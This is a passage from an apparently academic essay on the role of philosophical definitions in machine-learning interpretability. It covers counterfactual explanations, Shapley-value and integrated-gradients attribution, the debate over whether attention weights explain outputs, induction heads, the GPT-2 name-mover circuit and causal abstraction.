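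The analogy with temperature is limited because temperature is a single quantity, while people want several different things from explanations. Physicists also had boiling and freezing water as reference points for their scale. The third position is easy to agree with, because hardly anyone defends definitions that no result could change. It affects research only if researchers sometimes try methods that fail their current definition and, when one works, treat that as evidence against the definition. Kaufmann kept his standard despite a result that should have made him reconsider it.

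### What the historical record can show

Counting successes and failures is a biased way to decide between the two arguments, because it tends to understate the harm of excluding ideas. Researchers usually say in their papers when they derived a new experiment from a philosopher's distinction, but they seldom record the ideas they dropped because those ideas wouldn't count as explanations. We know what Kaufmann missed because of his positivism only because someone else ran the same experiment with a different philosophy, which rarely happens.

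Conceptual guidance also has effects that go unrecorded. A researcher who realizes in time that her probe cannot support the claim she had in mind will not publish the mistake, and nobody will credit the distinction that prevented it. There is no way to tell whether the mistakes avoided this way outnumber the studies that were discouraged. The most informative cases are those in which some people objected to a method on conceptual grounds and others used it anyway, because readers can compare the objection with the results.

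It can also be hard to tell from a paper whether the philosophy came first, because researchers can add philosophical vocabulary to a method after they have made it work. Analyzing a concept beforehand can have four outcomes, and a single case may show more than one.

- It supplied a method or control. Someone stated the conditions first, and a researcher built an experiment or a measure from them.
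- It exposed an error. Researchers had made a claim that their evidence did not support, and the analysis showed why, as Laplane's did when it separated four properties that biologists had been calling by one name.
- It ruled out something that later worked. People rejected or neglected a method or a conclusion because it did not fit their account, and others then succeeded with it, as Thomson did with the electron.
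- It made no difference. Researchers ignored the analysis, or would have done the same without it, which is what Weinberg believes about postwar physics.

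## Methods built from conditions laid down in advance: counterfactuals and Shapley values

Three popular methods for explaining a model's decisions date from 2017, and each starts from conditions that a good explanation should meet. One identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The other two divide an output among the inputs according to axioms, which are conditions that any fair division must satisfy. All three explain a decision in terms of the function that the network computes, not its neurons.

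### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation would tell Marta what changes to her application would have led the bank to approve it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people who want to understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, but it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000.

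Wachter and colleagues started from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. They adapted this condition to say that if a person S would not believe p unless q were true, then q explains why S believes p, whether or not p is true. In their version, the network replaces S, its score replaces the belief, and the applicant's data replace q. They also borrowed David Lewis's idea of the closest possible world, the one that differs least from ours while making a supposition true. An ideal counterfactual explanation therefore changes the applicant's data as little as possible.

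This gives an optimisation problem. For a network f, an applicant's data x and a desired score y′, find the altered data x′ that solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the score is far from the target, and d measures the distance between the altered data and the original data. In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum for one value of λ, then raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to y′.

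The answer depends heavily on d. If d adds up the changes in thousands of euros, the nearest application that gets Marta a loan has debts of about 18.3 and the same income, because her score responds more to debt than to income. If d adds up the squares of the changes, the nearest one has an income of 30.8 and debts of 19.0. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies among applicants, before adding them up. If this deviation is 10 for incomes and 5 for debts, the nearest application has an income of 32 and the same debts. Paying off debt, earning more, and doing a bit of both are each the correct answer for one of these distances.

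Wachter and colleagues found the same when they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With squared distances on the raw numbers, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6, both impossible. With the recommended distance, the same two students kept their grades and needed exam scores of 34.9 and 32.4. The explanations for the two black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged would not show that a prediction is independent of race, since it reports only some of the things the prediction depends on.

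Computer scientists did not need Lewis's philosophy to search for adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give it another label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that finding counterfactuals is almost the same problem. They used the philosophy to justify calling the solution an explanation, and to criticize the existing solutions, which are close to the original image but don't look like anything a camera would record, and so are not really possible worlds. The philosophy did not settle which distance to use, since philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure closeness between worlds. Wachter and colleagues left that choice to whoever knows the case.

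When several explanations are correct, Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people more than one, preferably quite different ones. This is sensible if Marta wants options, but it works less well if the bank picks which ones she sees. The method also treats income and debts as independent, although Marta might have to borrow for a course before she can earn more. Wachter and colleagues reply that a causal model of applicants' lives would be hard to build, and that people can check their data for errors without one.

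### Sharing out the score

Attribution methods give each input a number that represents its share in the output. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a model, his conditions compare the actual input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline.
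- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

Only one division meets all four. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

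φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In words, switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, note how much the output changes when i's turn comes, and average over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a version for machine learning. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the shares add up correctly, a missing input gets zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this theorem holds only once someone has chosen v.

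That choice can reverse an explanation. Compared with her neighbour, who earns 32 and owes 17, Marta gets −5 for her income and −9 for her debts, which add up to the 14-point difference between their scores. Compared with an applicant with no income, no debts and a score of 0, she gets +32.5 for her income and −37.5 for her debts. Both explanations satisfy every axiom, but her income counts against her in the first and strongly in her favour in the second.

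In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) based integrated gradients on axioms because no experiment they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered data. A common test is to alter the pixels a method rates highest and measure how far the network's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on.

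"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" starts from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with small changes to a feature, violate this axiom. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. This suits someone who wants to explain a decision in terms of the function the network computes, but it also means that the attributions can't contain any information about which neurons produced the output.

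Integrated gradients satisfy both. One moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance travelled in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Completeness then follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats symmetric inputs alike. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms and can give a different answer. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

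### AND and OR

Two logical functions, AND and OR, show what each family of methods captures. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. The table also includes a function that copies the first input. For all three functions, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| | AND | OR | Copy of input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when input 1 switches on first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
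| Gain when input 1 switches on second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Smallest change that flips the output | either input | both inputs | input 1 |

Suppose an output of 1 means that a bank rejects an applicant, and the inputs are a missed payment and a short time in her job. Under AND she needs to change only one of these to be accepted, and under OR she needs to change both. The Shapley values are one half each in either case, so she can't use them to work out how many she needs to change. Integrated gradients also give halves if we extend the functions smoothly, as x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Every method that is complete and treats symmetric inputs alike must give halves for both functions, since the two equal shares must add up to 1.

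The counterfactuals distinguish AND from OR, but a single counterfactual may not distinguish AND from a function that ignores the applicant's job. "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved the loan" is true of both. Shapley values distinguish these two functions. Giving the applicant both of AND's counterfactuals would too, though a function of many inputs may have more counterfactuals than anyone wants to read.

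### Random weights and random guessing

Many attribution methods for images produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that the method rates as important. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps against the condition that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels.

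Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which keeps the image visible whatever the network does. But the ranking of pixels by signed attribution lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as randomisation began.

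Defenders replied that the outcome depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This result is a fair objection to rejecting the method outright. It doesn't justify trusting the maps that failed, since a user looking at an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether the map reflects the network.

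Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something more general. Their user sees only the attributions for an input x, and wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a little, for example whether it rises or falls. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. For linearity, it is enough that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.
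- The feature can take values beyond the small range in question, and the baseline gives some weight to values just outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Then for every rule that the user might apply to the attributions,

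true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

where both rates are those for the worst case among the possible models. Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the attributions also gets 1.

The proof relies on completeness. If the output depends on a single feature, that feature's attribution must equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from x can give this average any value without affecting the function's behaviour near x. A function that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have exactly the same attribution.

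Training may never produce such awkward functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

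Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect whether small changes to a ten-pixel watermark affect it, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but it tests the counterfactual directly.

### Whether the axioms failed

The best defence of the axioms is that they are meant for dividing a total among inputs, not for predicting what would happen if an input were removed. Sundararajan and colleagues justify completeness with the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where someone may want to break the sum into parts. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each share. Economists use the same mathematics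 to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Passengers can divide a taxi fare fairly without knowing what the ride would have cost if one of them had stayed at home.

This defence is mostly right. Bilodeau's theorem shows that people cannot use Shapley values to predict the effects of changing an input, not that the values divide an output badly. But people do use them to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Yao argues that we should judge an explanation by the intervention it is meant to support, and by that standard Shapley values were the wrong tool for deciding which criteria to drop.

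The misunderstanding was not entirely the users' fault. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as a way to understand and improve a network's behaviour, and improving a network requires knowing what would happen if it were different. The axioms also leave part of the accounting question open, because they don't determine the baseline or the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values.

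### Attribution and counterfactuals in 2025 and 2026

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also criticizes the axioms. It shows that any method satisfying completeness, linearity, a version of the dummy condition and some continuity gives roughly the gradient multiplied by the input when the model is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity, choose attributions for very simple functions, and add these up to get attributions for complicated ones. One such choice gives each feature the average output over all values of the other features, which yields 0.5 and 0.5 for AND, and 1 and 1 for OR. An attribution method can therefore give different attributions for AND and OR if they don't have to add up to the output.

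According to another theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), if equally good models rank correlated features differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that the attributions sum to a given total. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which makes them stable but gives up ranking features within a correlated group.

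People still use attribution despite these objections. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in a position paper that calls for foundations before new methods, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 24 had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Three quarters said that explanations had helped at least moderately, though people who found them useful may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their precise objective, but note that a counterfactual can be perfectly accurate and still useless, for example if an applicant would have to be younger. They also list "axiomatic claims with no evidence" among the field's common faults.

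Researchers now also apply integrated gradients to the internal parts of language models to find circuits, which are sets of parts that carry out a particular task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores such methods by keeping the parts they rank highest, patching the rest with activations from another input, and checking how well the model still does the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking directly for this. The method leads the benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it also beat integrated gradients in the paper's own comparison. Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau's theorem doesn't apply to their method, because it produces an order instead of shares that must add up, and because it optimises a stated task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. After a single training step, its expected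 scores are a form of integrated gradients. Even a precisely stated task may be a poor one, however. Arora and colleagues note that the benchmark's main score mostly rewards large circuits, and that even a random ranking gets about 0.25.

Stating conditions in advance therefore produced a method in both families, although a very similar optimisation already existed for counterfactuals. Adebayo's condition provided a control, and Bilodeau's theorem exposed an error in how people read attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues also rejected plain gradients because they violate the sensitivity axiom, but Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. Gradients also beat SHAP and integrated gradients in some of the experiments on tabular data.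 The axiom probably did little harm, because many researchers kept using gradients.

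## The dispute over whether attention weights explain outputs

Attribution methods calculate the importance of inputs separately from the network's own computation. Attention weights seemed to provide the same information without a separate calculation, because the network already computes them when it produces an output. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 to make translation more accurate and, as Grimsley and colleagues note, did not claim that people could interpret it. Other researchers soon began to print heat maps, with the darkest shading on the words with the highest weights, and to read them as showing which words were responsible for an output.

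### What a heat map leaves out

Most of the models at issue in 2019 were not transformers but recurrent networks, which read a text in order, with an attention layer just before the output. An encoder gives each word t a list of numbers hₜ, called its hidden state, which also depends on the words around it. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. The weights are positive and add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, the output is then

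output = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ turns any score into a probability. This amounts to giving each word its own score, θ · hₜ, and averaging those scores with the attention weights.

Suppose such a network gives a film review a 1% probability of being positive, which corresponds to a weighted average score of −4.6. The word "waste" might have a score of −9.2 and half the weight, while every other word scores 0. Moving all the weight to "was" would then raise the probability to 50%. But the encoder might have spread its information over the whole review, so that every word scores about −4.6. Any weights would then give about 1%, and the heat map could still show "waste" in the darkest shade.

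### Shuffling and deleting weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether heat maps of attention weights explain predictions in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wallace had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

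Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification tasks, the average τ was between 0.07 and 0.49 with a recurrent encoder and between 0.60 and 0.79 with an encoder that processes each word separately. For recurrent encoders, agreement between the attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was similarly weak. They concede that gradients and deletions are not the true measure of importance either, so the disagreement doesn't establish which measure is wrong.

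"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different weights would change the output by shuffling each text's weights 100 times while leaving the hidden states alone. The output often barely changed, even when the network had originally put most of the weight on a few words. The paper then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, shifting the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. The main exception was medical records that the network classified as showing diabetes, where moving the weight did change the output, probably because a few words carry the evidence in those records.

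In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. In each of four datasets, for between 84% and 90% of the documents, neither zeroing the highest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision.

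This is so far only weak evidence against attention as an explanation. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Deleting one of them then has no effect, just as OR still outputs 1 when one of two inputs set to 1 changes to 0. Serrano and Smith's other test is better because it compares different rankings on the same document. They deleted weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradient often needed fewer deletions than ranking by attention. In every model with an encoder, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

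When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, decisions changed after far fewer deletions, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the suspicion that recurrent encoders spread information across words. An attention weight belongs to a hidden state, but people reading a heat map assign it to the word at that position. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which is a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title.

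### What Wiegreffe and Pinter changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparisons with gradients but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that compute them, and had chosen new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a heat map is meant to be one possible explanation, so finding another does not refute it.

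They first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training networks that had to give every word the same weight. They then trained a simpler network, which processes each word separately, with fixed weights from various sources. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
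|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences about films | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| News: world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 | | | |
| Newsgroups: baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | | | |

On the two news tasks, equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks as uninformative. Altering the weights is unlikely to change the output of a network that does not need attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights varied a great deal for records without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's success in altering them less impressive.

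Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversary in the last column, a complete network, to match the original's outputs while using different attention weights. This addresses their own objection about detached weights, and the results partly support Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one adversary's weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that weights are easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but say that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy.

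"Attention is not not Explanation" relies more on the simple network, which did much better with the original weights than with the adversary's on three of the four tasks. This shows that learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task. Like a probe, the test doesn't show that the original network's output depended on those words, because weights copied from a careful human reader's underlining might help the simple network just as much.

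Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about definitions is stronger. Some researchers want a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, and others want a faithful one, which matches what the network computes. Alternative weights don't count against a plausible explanation, which can only be tested by experiments with people. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense for faithful explanations, where the reply that a heat map is only one explanation among several is weaker. If almost any weights would have produced the same output, the output did not depend on which weights the network used, and none of the heat maps explains it.

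### The argument from surgical intervention

Grimsley and colleagues thought that both sides lacked a clear standard and supplied one from Woodward's account, on which causes are what one could manipulate to change an effect. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant variables constant.
2. Nobody can intervene surgically on the attention weights of a neural network that processes text.
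3. So attention weights cannot provide causal explanations of what such a network does.
4. So any explanation that they do provide must be non-causal.

They defend the second premise by arguing that attention is one part of a larger system. The weights result from a long series of calculations on the text, and both 2019 studies altered the weights without controlling the earlier layers. Since very different weights gave the same output, they infer that the output must depend on more than attention. They illustrate the problem with a diagram in which one variable affects another only through several intermediate variables. If a researcher holds those constant, changing the first variable has no effect on the last. In networks with hundreds of millions of interdependent parameters, they conclude, "explanation is ruled out entirely" without access to all the relevant variables and the ability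 to manipulate them or hold them constant.

This requirement is stronger than Woodward's. Marta's debts affect her score only through the burden neuron, so if the bank had to hold that neuron constant while changing her debts, her score would never change and her debts would not help explain her rejection. Woodward requires only that the manipulation affect the outcome through the supposed cause, including whatever that cause goes on to change. Jain and Wallace's experiment meets this condition. They replaced the weights but kept the hidden states, so the change could affect the recomputed output only through the weights. Grimsley and colleagues object that this detached the weights from earlier layers, but the experiment meets Woodward's condition because of that detachment.

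Wiegreffe and Pinter object instead that the network might never produce such weights by itself. Similarly, a doctor who gives patients a hundred times the normal dose of a drug has intervened on the dose, but learns little about the effects of normal doses. Grimsley and colleagues present their argument as a stronger version of this objection, but they claim that no intervention on the weights is possible, while Wiegreffe and Pinter question which interventions are informative.

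A better reason for the premise, which they do not give, is that the weights add up to 1, so nobody can raise one word's weight without lowering another's. But a researcher can treat the whole set of weights as one variable, as Jain and Wallace did when they shuffled it, or alter the attention layer's output. Even if both 2019 experiments had been clumsy, later ones might not be.

Grimsley and colleagues recommend replacing causal explanations with several non-causal kinds. One is mathematical explanation, such as using a graph of the bridges of Königsberg to explain why nobody can cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. They admit that most theories of explanation require an explanans that people can divide into separate statements or causes, and that deep networks are hard to divide this way.

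Their conclusion also varies in scope. In one place they say that attention weights alone cannot serve as causal explanations, which the earlier experiments support fairly well for recurrent classifiers. In other places they say that current language networks are too deep to be explained causally by manipulating any of their parts. Researchers have since tested this wider claim on transformers.

### Induction heads

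Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head's attention weights determine which positions it draws on, and a separate set of learned weights determines what it copies from them. Researchers who study heads examine both and then intervene in the model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding word to each position, so the induction head can find the position that followed A last time and copy what is there.

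In earlier work, members of the group had found and named a cluster of behaviours without defining it exactly. They adopted an operational definition only when they turned to larger models. Under this definition, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence in a repeated random sequence, and raise that token's probability.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied transformers of many sizes and found that those with at least two layers abruptly developed induction heads early in training. These attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. As expected from this mechanism, they also became worse at predicting text that broke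 an earlier pattern, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

Both changes could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their largest models and call the evidence for those models correlational.

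*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the ablations by setting the output of every induction head to zero on artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads form. In a simplified transformer, they traced the process to three dimensions of the space of possible weights and found that the time it takes grows with the square of the text's length.

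### Mary, John and 26 heads

The most detailed causal explanation of this kind concerns GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

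The proposed explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that John has already appeared. Others, the "S-inhibition heads", pass this information to the "name mover heads", which put less attention on John and copy Mary to the output.

They found these heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. The replacement output came from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output to the name movers, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to John, and the model's preference for Mary fell. This intervention affects the model's output through attention weights. It avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights because the name movers computed their new weights from an altered input.

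The circuit shows why one cannot read attention weights as importance. Two heads attend to Mary just as the name movers do, but make the model less likely to output "Mary". On a heat map, their attention would look like evidence for the right answer. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to John's second mention, but they use information about where he was first mentioned, which an earlier head has moved there. Serrano and Smith had suspected that recurrent encoders move information between words in much the same way.

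Holding other things constant proved difficult, as Grimsley and colleagues had warned. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for Mary fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Anyone relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues had been able to find them because path patching measured their direct effect on the output.

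Wang and colleagues also cite Jain and Wallace as a reason to test their own explanation, and set three criteria for it:

- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. It reached 87% of the model's average preference for the right name.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets for which the gap was 87% of the model's original preference.
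- Minimality: every head in the circuit makes a difference. Each one did, though some made a difference of only about 1%.

So the explanation is incomplete, and it also leaves out the layers between the attention layers, some of which the model needs for the task. But it helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Since the model depends on noticing which name is repeated, they added a sentence that repeats Mary's name too. The model then preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case.

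### Whether anyone was deterred

There is little sign that the impossibility argument led anyone to give up on attention. Wang and colleagues do not cite it. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions Grimsley and colleagues among those who had concerns about Jain and Wallace's approach, but does not treat their argument as a reason to abandon attention. Some researchers may still have dropped a project because of the argument without saying so.

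Jain and Wallace had more influence, much of it constructive. *Order in the Court* credits their critique with inspiring several attempts to repair attention-based explanations, for example by making the weights sparser or by accounting for the size of what each weight multiplies. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) is another such attempt. Heat maps also remained in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation. It repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that a heat map need not be the only explanation, and it removes the top-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

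Stating conditions first helped in Jain and Wallace's case, because their two conditions supplied tests and exposed the mistaken assumption that the most heavily weighted words must be responsible for the output. Grimsley and colleagues were right that weights alone are not a causal explanation, and researchers on attention heads don't treat them as one. But Grimsley and colleagues also concluded that intervening on a network's parts could not provide causal explanations, and two years later other researchers were using interventions to provide them. The conclusion seems to have done little harm, mainly because those researchers went ahead anyway.

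## From the philosophy of causation to causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues showed by intervention that 26 attention heads affect GPT-2's choice between the names "Mary" and "John", and described what those heads do as a short algorithm. But a head can affect the choice without performing the role described in the algorithm. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. Roughly, every intervention on the algorithm must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

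### What came from the philosophy of causation

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues base their approach on causal explanation as Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl understand it. Knowing all the weights is not enough to understand a network, so they ask when a simpler causal account is faithful to the detailed one.

A causal model in Pearl's sense is a list of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and recalculating everything that depends on it. Neural networks and short algorithms both fit this description, so one can compare the effects of intervening on each. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) draws on Christopher Hitchcock's idea that having a particular causal structure means that certain counterfactual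 statements about interventions are true of the system.

A simple algorithm leaves out most of what happens in a network. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to get from the network to the algorithm: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They connect the first and third to philosophy. David Lewis and Woodward asked how reliably a cause produces its effect when background conditions vary, which we need to know before ignoring those conditions. Stephen Yablo asked how finely we should describe a cause. If someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson. It would have pecked at scarlet too, so the shades of red should count as one value.

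Merging can also go too far and group values that have different effects. Suppose someone explains the bank's network with an algorithm that records only whether an applicant's burden is above zero. Marta's burden is 5 and her neighbour's is 1, so the algorithm predicts that replacing Marta's burden with her neighbour's would change nothing, but in fact the replacement gets Marta her loan.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the definition behind the framework in 2019, for causal models in general. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into an experimental method. Williams and colleagues note that formal philosophical work on causation partly influenced the result. This is fair, though Pearl and Halpern are computer scientists, and much of the work consisted of making the ideas exact.

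### The definitions

The framework has four main parts:

- High-level model: the proposed algorithm, written as a causal model with inputs, outputs and a few variables in between.
- Alignment: a separate group of neurons for each of the algorithm's variables, and a rule that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group.
- Interchange intervention: a run of the network on one input, the base, in which a group's activations come from a run on another input, the source. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets the variable to the value it has for the source.
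- Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA): the share of these interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. IIA measures how often the two procedures give the same output.

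An interchange intervention is activation patching with a stricter test. Researchers who patch activations usually check whether the output changes, or by how much. In an interchange intervention, the algorithm must also predict the new output.

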